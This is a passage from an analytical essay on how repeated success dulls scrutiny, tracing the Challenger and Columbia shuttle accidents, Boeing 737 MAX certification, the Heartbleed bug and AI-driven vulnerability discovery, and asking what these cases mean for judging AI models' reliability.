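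Worse damage followed in April 1985, at the joint between a booster and its nozzle. The first ring never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the maximum calculated on the assumption that it would seal. Gas had also begun to erode the second ring. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to him that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, the analysis for the field joints should be suspect too. Mulloy replied that the old leak test had let a bad ring through, and that NASA now tested the nozzle joints at a higher pressure.

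That leak test was making the erosion worse. Technicians pumped air between the rings, which could blow holes in the putty, and during launch the holes focused hot gas into jets that burned the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure for the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Engineers at both organisations knew about the connection but accepted it because at low pressure the putty could hide a ring that didn't seal.

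The problem received considerable attention in 1985. Thiokol set up a task force and listed 43 possible designs for the field joint. In July, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers of "a catastrophe of the highest order". In August, NASA headquarters received a detailed briefing on every known case of erosion. The briefing called for faster work on a solution and concluded that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime. The Rogers Commission later thought the briefing contained enough information to require a fix before the next flight.

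The task force struggled to get staff and support. In December Thiokol proposed closing the problem in NASA's tracking system while work on it continued. When the commission asked the Thiokol manager Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, the system listed the problem as closed, which NASA's managers later called an error.

### The flights missing from the comparison

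On the evening before the launch, engineers at Thiokol worried about the cold, and the company advised against launching below 53°F. Its managers then overruled the engineers. According to the Rogers Commission, the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the advice or the engineers' continuing opposition. The joints were at about 31°F at launch.

During the evening's discussions, managers looked at temperatures only for the flights with field-joint damage. These ranged from 53 to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. Including the undamaged flights would have shown that all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

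The higher leak-test pressure might explain the damage instead of the cold, because most of the damage came after NASA introduced that pressure on the field joints in 1984. But of the 15 flights at that pressure, six had damage, including all four cold ones. If damage were unrelated to temperature, all four cold flights would be among the six about once in 90 times.

People at NASA had often cited safe flights as evidence that the joint was sound. Nobody included the undamaged flights in this comparison, where they would have been evidence of danger.

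### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that people at NASA disagreed enormously about how likely they were to lose a shuttle. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports estimates ranging from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Engineers at Marshall put the chance that the main engines would cause a failure at 1 in 300, while engineers at the manufacturer put it at 1 in 10,000 and NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000.

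The shuttle's record was too short to support the managers' figure. By the 3/n rule, 24 flights without a loss rule out only loss rates above about 12%. Other rockets gave even less reason to believe the figure, since 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed. By early 2003 NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more by then would have been less than one in a million.

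Feynman could not tell whether the managers believed their number. They may have wanted to reassure the government and protect their funding, in which case success had not misled them. But he thought officials had fooled themselves about the rings. Erosion had reached a third of a ring's radius, and a ring in a test had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so some officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

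### Foam

Columbia's accident began with the foam that kept ice from forming on the shuttle's external fuel tank. The design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, because even a light press of a thumbnail could mark the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The tank shed debris anyway on the first flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives an average of 143 marks on the tiles after each flight and attributes most of them to foam.

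Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a block of foam that workers had shaped by hand. It sat near the point where the shuttle joined the tank. Cameras recorded the left ramp losing foam on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures. After the first known loss, in 1983, NASA repaired the tiles and closed the problem report without correcting the foam. After a loss in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk" while another said that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue". An accepted risk is still a danger, but over time NASA's managers stopped distinguishing between the two descriptions.

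In December 1988, debris from a booster left 707 marks on the shuttle Atlantis and knocked off a tile. The exposed spot happened to lie over a thick aluminium plate. The mission's commander later said that without the plate, the heat of re-entry might have burned through. NASA switched to a better material for the part that had shed the debris, and closed the issue.

In October 2002 a foot-long piece of the bipod ramp hit one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required managers to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers had classed every earlier ramp loss they knew of as an anomaly. This time they instead assigned someone to study the cause, and let the deadline slip until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's.

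According to the slides for the next flight's review, foam had not yet caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, and the probability of losing ramp foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board remarked that it would have been equally accurate to call the probability just as high. A safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramps would keep their foam. Its calculation excluded three known losses, ignored the flights for which NASA had no pictures, and included the right-hand ramp, where no one had ever seen foam loss. The board itself estimated a loss on about one flight in ten.

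Foam struck the leading edge of Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch. In 1988 mission control had asked the crew of Atlantis to inspect damage to their shuttle with a camera on its robotic arm. Columbia had no arm on this flight, and managers declined to request pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers were also under pressure to launch a section of the space station by 19 February 2004, which required ten flights in less than 16 months. The board concluded that this deadline had influenced the decision to keep flying after October, so the reassuring record was only part of the reason.

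### Why following the rules did not help

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in her study of Challenger and later worked for the Columbia board. She writes in *System Effects* that NASA's engineers received confusing information. Flights with little or no damage often followed flights with damage, which persuaded the engineers they had fixed the problem. Other damage occurred in such unusual conditions, like the record cold of January 1985, that they did not expect it again. When damage became frequent, they took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. Unexpected faults turned up on every mission, so one more did not seem alarming.

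This is different from rule-breaking, because people who break a rule usually know it and may hide it. NASA's staff presented the damage at formal reviews designed to challenge their reasoning, and they believed that by following the rules they had done everything they could to make the flight safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected to Feynman's comparison of the launches with Russian roulette because a person playing roulette knows that the next shot may kill, while NASA's managers did not think they were taking that kind of risk.

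The distinction is less clear than it sounds. The same board found that NASA had broken its own limits on debris on every mission. Marshall never told the next level of management about the 1985 launch constraint, although the rules required it to. People mostly did follow the procedure for making exceptions. Any one exception could look reasonable, but together they cancelled the requirement.

Vaughan also disagrees with the Rogers Commission, which blamed managers for not passing information upwards. She argues that everyone at NASA knew about the erosion, but that the hierarchy hid how serious it was because senior reviewers depended on the analysis of the teams below them. The record partly supports both views. Headquarters had the full history of erosion by August 1985, but several senior officials had not heard about the effect of cold.

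Vaughan wrote most of the Columbia board's chapter comparing the two accidents, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes, so the board's agreement with her is not independent confirmation. The engineering records behind the comparison are better evidence, but NASA probably accepted many other anomalies that never hurt anyone, and no inquiry looked for those. NASA did stop flights for faults that looked plainly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct.

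### Trimming until something breaks

William Starbuck and Frances Milliken's earlier explanation of the Challenger accident, *Challenger* (1988), gave success a more direct role in creating the danger. They argued that repeated successes change what decision-makers believe about the chance of future success. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, then keep adjusting the system as they learn from experience. These adjustments, which Starbuck and Milliken called fine-tuning, lower the real chance of success and continue until there is a serious failure.

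In Vaughan's account, success changes how people interpret the damage, but the risk could stay the same. In Starbuck and Milliken's, success leads people to change the system, so the risk grows as successes accumulate. Suppose a machine starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each use, and its operators economise after every success in a way that raises this chance by a tenth. They would have about a 70% chance of a failure within 50 uses, compared with 5% if they had left the machine alone. After 49 successes, the risk of failure on the fiftieth use would be just over 1 in 10.

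The foam fits Vaughan's account better, because the amount shed stayed fairly constant over the shuttle's life. The main engines fit Starbuck and Milliken's account better. At first NASA would certify an engine for a given time only if two sample engines had each run for twice as long without failing. Feynman traced how NASA weakened this rule for the turbine blades in the fuel pumps. It began to let blades run for as long as the shortest run after which inspectors had found a crack, which removed the factor of two. It then counted a blade as failed only if it broke completely. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote. The O-rings fall between the two accounts. Their condition got worse as NASA changed its procedures, but the main change was a stricter leak test, which NASA had not introduced to save money.

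Fine-tuning also describes what happened to NASA as a whole in the 1990s. A 1995 report called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system", and NASA used this description to justify handing more of the work to a contractor and supervising it less directly. The shuttle's budget and workforce both fell by more than 40% in a decade. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered the description wrong and the cuts harmful, though it also blamed constant pressure from the White House and Congress to save money. This was the closest the shuttle came to blackboxing in Latour's sense, because the people responsible for it examined it less closely.

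The accounts also suggest different remedies. If trimming is the problem, an organisation can set its margins in advance and refuse to trade them away. That would not have been enough for the foam, because the written limit never changed and people stopped treating violations as important. Someone outside the project would have had to reassess the damage.

### Near-misses in experiments and rocket launches

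Outside the two inquiries, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested part of the explanation in experiments on near-misses, which they define as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they first asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager similarly after a near-miss and a success, but clearly differently after a failure.

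A second set of experiments looked at how near-misses affect what people do next. In one, everyone received data on the chance of failure, and one group also read a paragraph about past near-misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Feeling safer after surviving a danger can be rational, but Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The participants had no launch schedule to keep and no managers to please, so the effect does not depend on NASA's particular pressures. However, their missions were imaginary, and a real shuttle programme has months of analysis to correct a first impression.

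How people describe a near-miss seems to matter a good deal. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin on hazards such as hurricanes. The researchers found that people who saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks. The effect reversed when people saw the same kind of event as a disaster that almost happened. People could have seen Atlantis's return in 1988 either way.

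In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organisations around the world that launch rockets into orbit, and compared how much each one's past successes and past failures improved its later performance. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. This fits the idea that success teaches people little about a system's weaknesses. It does not show that success made anybody check less, because an organisation could keep checking just as hard and still learn little from launches that went well.

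However, lessons from failure fade. UT Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes a cycle in which a serious accident pushes an organisation towards safety and away from efficiency and innovation. The effect then weakens, and other priorities return until the next serious error. After Challenger, NASA created a new safety office, but the safety staff at each centre still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Vaughan reports that political and budget decisions undid other reforms over the following years.

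The flight software group, unlike other parts of the shuttle programme, had kept its standards high throughout. The programmers passed each finished version to a separate group, which tested it as a suspicious customer would. These testers had found errors only about six times, and the programmers treated each error as very serious and studied how it had arisen. Feynman considered the system excellent, but managers had recently suggested cutting the tests as unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history. He advised them to save money by asking for fewer changes to the software, and to keep testing every change as thoroughly as before.

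## Airliners and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners are probably the best example of a technology that people kept examining after it had succeeded. In 1929 there were 51 fatal accidents on commercial aeroplanes, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate there would now be more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year, according to a book review published by the LSE. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), reports that by 2019 the five-year average was one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. JATR was a team from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and nine foreign regulators. The FAA set it up because a new airliner, the Boeing 737 MAX, had crashed twice in five months.

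### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA has to approve each new airliner design before it can carry passengers. For any system whose failure could destroy the aircraft, it asks for an average of more than a billion flight hours between failures. The sociologist John Downer notes in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that a single test unit would have to run for over 114,000 years to show this.

Regulators reached this number by rough division. At the time, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed all the systems together at most one accident in ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, which is one in a billion hours.

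Manufacturers calculate that they meet this target by multiplying the failure probabilities of duplicate units, which assumes that the units fail independently. But engines can fail together, as Ariane 5's guidance units did. Birds fly in flocks, so an aircraft that hits one with its left engine may well hit another with its right. The calculations also depend on disputed tests. Engineers fire freshly killed birds (thawed ones have lost moisture) from a cannon into a running engine, but they still argue about which birds to use, how many and how fast. Downer concludes that such tests could never justify a claim of one in a billion. Yet airliners in service have been about as reliable as the calculations predicted.

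Strictly, an airliner's service record can confirm only the figure for the whole aircraft, not the one for each system. Suppose 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly ten hours a day. By the 3/n rule, they would need less than two years without a crash caused by their systems to support the figure of one in ten million hours for the whole aircraft. They would need more than 160 years to support one in a billion hours for a single system.

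### How airliners became reliable

Downer's explanation is that regulators do not really predict reliability from tests. They look at how earlier airliners performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and expect the new one to perform about as well. This works under three conditions:

- **Design stability.** Manufacturers have refined the same basic airframe for almost 70 years. They waited until military aircraft had used fly-by-wire controls (which replace mechanical linkages with electronic signals) and composite materials for decades before putting either in airliners, although both promised to save fuel.
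- **Service experience.** Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft almost continuously, so rare problems have many chances to appear.
- **Learning from failures.** Investigators sometimes search the ocean floor for years to find the cause of a crash. After two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, they traced the cause to metal fatigue at the corners of the windows, which pressure tests had failed to reveal.

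The conditions depend on one another. Many of the lessons are specific, such as how metal fatigues around a certain pattern of rivets in damp, salty air. If designers changed the airframe radically, these lessons would no longer apply, and engineers would have to learn new ones from new accidents. In *Anatomy of a disaster*, Downer (2010) argues that some failures are not errors that anyone could have foreseen, using the example of a 1988 accident in which part of an Aloha Airlines fuselage failed in flight. If he is right, engineers could not have found every fault before passengers flew, however careful they were.

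Success did not end this scrutiny, partly because people outside the manufacturers carry it out. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but neither builds aircraft nor approves them. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to cooperate, since airlines avoid aircraft with a reputation for crashing. The system can respond quickly even when nobody dies. After an Airbus A320 suddenly lost height in October 2025, regulators required a software change to protect flight computers against data corrupted by solar radiation. *Solar radiation and aircraft electronics* (Learmount, 2025) reports that by 1 December, Airbus said only about 100 of its A320-series aircraft still needed the change.

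However, this kind of scrutiny usually begins with a failure, so engineers have much less reason to look at a part that has never caused trouble.

### Technologies that cannot learn this way

When a technology changes quickly, its track record loses much of its value with each change. Downer's example within aviation is Concorde, a supersonic airliner with new wings, alloys and landing gear. It made only about 50,000 flights in 27 years and had one fatal crash. At the recent worldwide average crash rate, an airliner would have about a 2% chance of crashing in that many flights.

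Nuclear reactors have run for too few hours, and vary too much in design, for their record to establish how reliable they are. There were only about 400 in 2011, with several basic designs and many local modifications. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the nuclear age began, they would have accumulated less than a tenth of the hours needed to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. The industry also can't accept the accidents it would learn from. Downer therefore wants governments to plan for the effects of a meltdown instead of relying on calculations that it won't happen. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) extends the argument, saying that understanding why airliners rarely crash should make people doubt claims that other technologies are equally reliable.

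The engineering historian Edward Constant objected that "most of our stuff works most of the time", whatever sociologists think of the tests. Downer accepts this for most engineering but replies, rightly it seems, that a claimed failure rate of one in a billion leaves no room for even small errors in a test.

His evidence on Concorde is weaker. One crash in 50,000 flights is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 2 million, and other airliners of Concorde's time crashed more often than today's.

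Another problem is how to tell a small change from a large one. Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many engineers saw the move to composites as radical. Downer replies that this view only shows how conservative the engineers were. But if every innovation that works counts as a small change, no evidence could contradict Downer's theory. The theory needs a way to measure change before anyone knows how an aircraft will perform, and the 737 MAX shows how difficult that is.

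### A new aircraft on an old certificate

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX, the twelfth variant, in March 2017. To compete with Airbus's new A320neo, Boeing gave the MAX larger, more efficient engines.

Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft has to show only that the changes and the areas they affect meet the requirements. JATR concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, and that FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a variant. No criteria existed for deciding when a design had become too old to modify further.

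The larger engines, mounted in a different position, tended to push the aircraft's nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS got this angle from a sensor on the side of the fuselage.

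Boeing kept these sensors unchanged from the previous 737, and none of its changes affected them, so they fell outside the review. But the sensors now affected a new function. On the earlier aircraft a false reading could cause confusing warnings, and on the MAX it could also make the aircraft dive. JATR recommended that reviews cover the areas that affect a change as well as the areas it affects.

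The MAX's similarity to the earlier 737 also helped Boeing avoid newer requirements. The FAA allowed it to leave out a modern system for displaying and prioritising warnings, which new designs had commonly included since 1982. Boeing argued that installing one would be impractical and expensive, and that differences between models could confuse pilots. Boeing assumed that MAX pilots would already have flown the previous model, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737.

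### How MCAS grew stronger

Boeing originally designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, and its engineers did not consider it novel, partly because a military tanker already used a version. During flight tests they found that the MAX also handled unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved extending MCAS to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. MCAS could now move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6 in the original design.

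Boeing did not update its safety analysis, which covered an earlier version of the software requirements with only the high-speed settings. Boeing reasoned that high speed was the critical case. It also judged that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because it assumed pilots would undo each activation before the next began.

A similar shortcut hid the danger of relying on one sensor. The MAX had two, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had analysed what it took to be the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. It had already classed this case as catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS made a false reading from one sensor dangerous even when the other sensor was working. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*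 (2020) reports that a Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. Boeing still delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor at a time.

Boeing's calculations made a false activation of MCAS look less likely than it was. The company classed the failure as hazardous, one level below catastrophic, which meant it should happen no more than once in ten million hours. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in certain conditions. The failure itself could therefore be as common as once in 10,000 hours. In JATR's view, the 1 in 1,000 figure was a guide for choosing flight tests and was never meant for this calculation.

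### Four seconds

Boeing relied mainly on the pilot to counter a false activation of MCAS. The FAA's guidance for test pilots was to allow one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. Manufacturers had come to assume that airline pilots would respond within the same four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees a second, or just over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

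JATR found no studies that supported the four-second figure. Unlike a test pilot, an airline pilot on a routine flight does not know which fault is coming, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer even with faults they expected. The three-second reaction time dates back to 1968 or earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Autopilots have since become so reliable that pilots may no longer watch them as closely, but the number in the guidance stayed the same. The success of autopilots seems to have weakened a safeguard on which a later technology depended.

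Boeing had its own evidence against the assumption. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The company repeated this finding in at least six internal documents over the following years. The House Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, airlines or pilots, and the rules did not require it to.

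### Employees acting for the regulator

Boeing did much of the checking itself. Like most aviation regulators, the FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on the agency's behalf. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) describes such oversight as "regulating the social in lieu of the technical". The regulator judges whether the experts are trustworthy because it cannot repeat all their work.

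About 1,500 people at Boeing worked in the organisation that held this authority, while the FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then passed them to Boeing. The FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments across several documents and groups. JATR did not object to delegation itself but believed that more FAA involvement would probably have produced a safer design.

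The employees who acted for the FAA still worked for Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure. Some of these employees raised concerns about MCAS within Boeing, but the House Committee found that they did not report them to the FAA.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Denpasar, Indonesia, with a replacement sensor that gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The flight landed safely in Jakarta. The captain logged the warnings but did not mention the switches that had solved the problem.

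The next day another crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots had never heard of MCAS, because the FAA had let Boeing leave it out of their manual. Boeing had asked to do so within hours of approving the stronger version of MCAS, which the FAA officials who agreed did not know about. A warning that the two sensors disagreed should have been standard, but it did not work on more than 80% of the MAX fleet. Boeing had known this since August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

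The FAA responded in November by ordering additions to the flight manual that told pilots what to do if the stabilizer moved on its own, but it let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, again after a false sensor reading. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the deaths on the two flights to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

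Investigating accidents had made flying safer for decades, but in this case it was too slow to prevent the second crash.

### The good record and the need to save money

Boeing was under severe cost and schedule pressure. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Across Southwest's firm orders and options, the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and the programme cut 2,000 hours from one set of electronics tests. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact".

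That plan is hard to explain as forgetfulness, because the staff knew that novelty would attract scrutiny and chose a description that would avoid it. In Latour's account, people stop examining a machine because it works, but Boeing had a financial reason to make a new function look like one that already worked.

Other failures look more like the result of honest trust. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, said that when he approved the stronger MCAS he did not know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. JATR found that engineers had reused data and assumptions from earlier aircraft without checking closely enough that they still applied. Even without pressure, people could overlook a sensor that had been on the previous model for years.

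The sources differ in emphasis. Democratic staff wrote the House Committee's report and blamed Boeing's management and an FAA too close to the company. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. JATR concentrated on how the approval process worked. However, the sources agree on the main technical facts, and the account of the cost pressure relies largely on Boeing's own documents.

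The pressure probably did more to cause the concealment, and the 737's record did more to make the gaps in the review seem acceptable. Without a trusted predecessor, Boeing would have had to certify a new aircraft and train pilots to fly it, however much it wanted to save money. But it would have had little reason to keep adding to a design from 1967 if it had not been under pressure. The record also mattered regardless of anyone's beliefs, because the rules made a modified aircraft easier to approve than a new one.

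The MAX complicates Downer's account because it looked like the sort of small change he considers safe. Boeing kept most of the old parts but changed what depended on them, so the design had changed more than a list of new parts would suggest.

### Oversight after the crashes

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in the United States in November 2020. FAA (2022) lists the safety issues in its review, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabilizer. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots must now train for it in a simulator.

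In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA also approves the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf. An expert panel created under the law reported in February 2024 that these employees had become more independent, but that Boeing could still retaliate against them, for example through their pay.

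A month earlier, a panel covering an unused door had blown off a 737 MAX in flight. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* recounts that nobody died, partly because the seats next to the panel were empty. Investigators found that workers had left out the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. This was a manufacturing error, so stricter review of the design would not have caught it. The FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, then raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. Since 2019 it had inspected every new MAX itself before delivery, and in September 2025 it began to let Boeing share that work again. Regulators have to relax such measures at some point, but each time they do, they rely more on the manufacturer's recent record.

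### AI models replaced every few months

AI models easily meet one of Downer's conditions, service experience. A model that performs a million tasks a day completes more tasks in little over an hour than Concorde made flights in its lifetime.

Stability is much harder for AI developers. When Boeing modified the 737, it could at least list the parts it had changed. A developer that trains a new model may change every weight, and cannot say which behaviours have stayed the same. If it replaces its model every four months, a fault that takes six months of use to appear may never show up in the version people are watching. A developer that calls a new model safe because it resembles the last one has less evidence than Boeing had when it made the same argument about the 737 MAX.

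Lessons from an AI model's failures carry over only partly to later models. Developers can turn each incident into a test and run it on every new model, much as aircraft manufacturers add to their design rules after a crash. The test would catch the same failure if it recurred in the same form, but it may miss the same weakness in a different task if the developer never learns why the model failed. The Comet investigators, by contrast, knew why the metal had cracked, so their lesson also applied to new cabin designs.

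Downer's conditions matter most where a single failure would be intolerable, and much less for a writing assistant whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. Even in more serious uses, keeping an old model has a drawback, because its replacement may make far fewer errors. Aircraft manufacturers let the military try new technology first and gave up fuel savings while they waited. An AI developer that followed their example would keep its newest model out of the most dangerous uses until the model had a long record in safer ones. It would still have to check how similar the two kinds of use were.

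## Widely used software and cryptography

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free software library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. The flaw let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory. It had been in released versions for two years when its discoverers announced it on 7 April 2014. Investigators learn from plane crashes because crashes are obvious, but a server with Heartbleed kept working normally, and an attack left no trace in its ordinary logs. Two years of heavy use therefore gave nobody a reason to look for the flaw.

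### What Heartbleed exposed

The flaw was in a feature called the heartbeat, which lets two computers check that the connection between them is still open. One sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the actual length. If a message contained one letter but its stated length was 64,000, the server returned the letter and then whatever was next to it in memory, up to about 64 kilobytes. An attacker could repeat this as often as they liked.

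That memory might hold passwords, or the private key a website uses to prove its identity. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, doubted at first that anyone could get a private key this way. It put up a test server as a challenge, and two people had succeeded by the end of the day.

Robin Seggelmann, a German doctoral student, had contributed the feature, and the OpenSSL developer who reviewed it missed the error too. Netcraft, a company that surveys web servers, counted about half a million secure sites with the feature switched on, or 17.5% of the total. Durumeric and colleagues (2014) estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted sites had been vulnerable.

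Very few people maintained this code. Steve Marquess, who handled the project's finances, wrote in *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride* (2014) that OpenSSL usually received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. The donations amounted to less than half a cent a year for each of the half a million vulnerable sites. The project also earned money from contracts, but never as much as $1 million in a year.

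### Many users, few readers

Organisations could use OpenSSL without reading its source code. Because the code was public and a huge number of organisations depended on it, it was natural to suppose that many of them had read it, and programmers had a saying, from a 1990s essay by Eric Raymond, that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Most website operators got OpenSSL as part of a larger package, and each could assume that people with more expertise had checked it. A company that paid for a review would have borne the whole cost and shared the benefit with its competitors.

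By using a program, people find many of the errors that make it crash or give a wrong answer, without reading any code. Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, appeared only when someone sent a message with a false length, which ordinary users never do. Their use had therefore tested OpenSSL thoroughly against accidents but hardly at all against attack.

This differs slightly from the failure Latour described, because it isn't clear that people ever examined OpenSSL closely and then stopped. Far more people came to rely on it, but the number checking it barely changed.

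Within three weeks of the announcement, the Linux Foundation had set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, and companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon had pledged $3.9 million over three years. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside audit of the code, and supported a few other neglected projects. But it could not support every project. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw that had been in Log4j since 2013. A few volunteers maintained Log4j, which ran inside a vast number of business programs.

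In January 2026 the OpenSSL project fixed twelve flaws, all of which the security company AISLE had found with an AI system. Some dated from around 2000 or earlier, so the people who reviewed the code after Heartbleed had missed them.

### Flaws older than the people looking for them expected

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had decided not to release the model generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it wanted defenders to use the model first.

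The oldest flaw in the announcement had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD's developers are known for reviewing their code for security, and people often choose it for firewalls. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD. Another flaw had been in the operating system FreeBSD for 17 years and could have given an attacker complete control of some servers. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and turned up several dozen other findings. The company put the cost of that search at under $20,000.

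A third flaw was in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to process video. The flaw was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it. The underlying mistake dated from 2003 but was harmless until programmers reorganised the code around it in 2010, much as the number conversion on Ariane 4 was harmless until engineers reused it on a different rocket.

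By the 3/n rule, five million runs without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1 in 1.7 million, but only for inputs like the ones in the tests. An attacker needs to find only one input that fails, and can then send it every time.

### The gap between finding and fixing

By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the rise to AI. Many of the flaws had been there for years, so the rise does not mean that software suddenly got worse, though some are probably in new code that AI wrote and people reviewed too quickly.

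Repairs have lagged far behind discovery. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 others that maintainers had been told about but that were not marked as fixed, which puts the marked share at about 4%. The true share may well be higher, because such a list can lag behind repairs and maintainers have had little time to deal with the latest reports.

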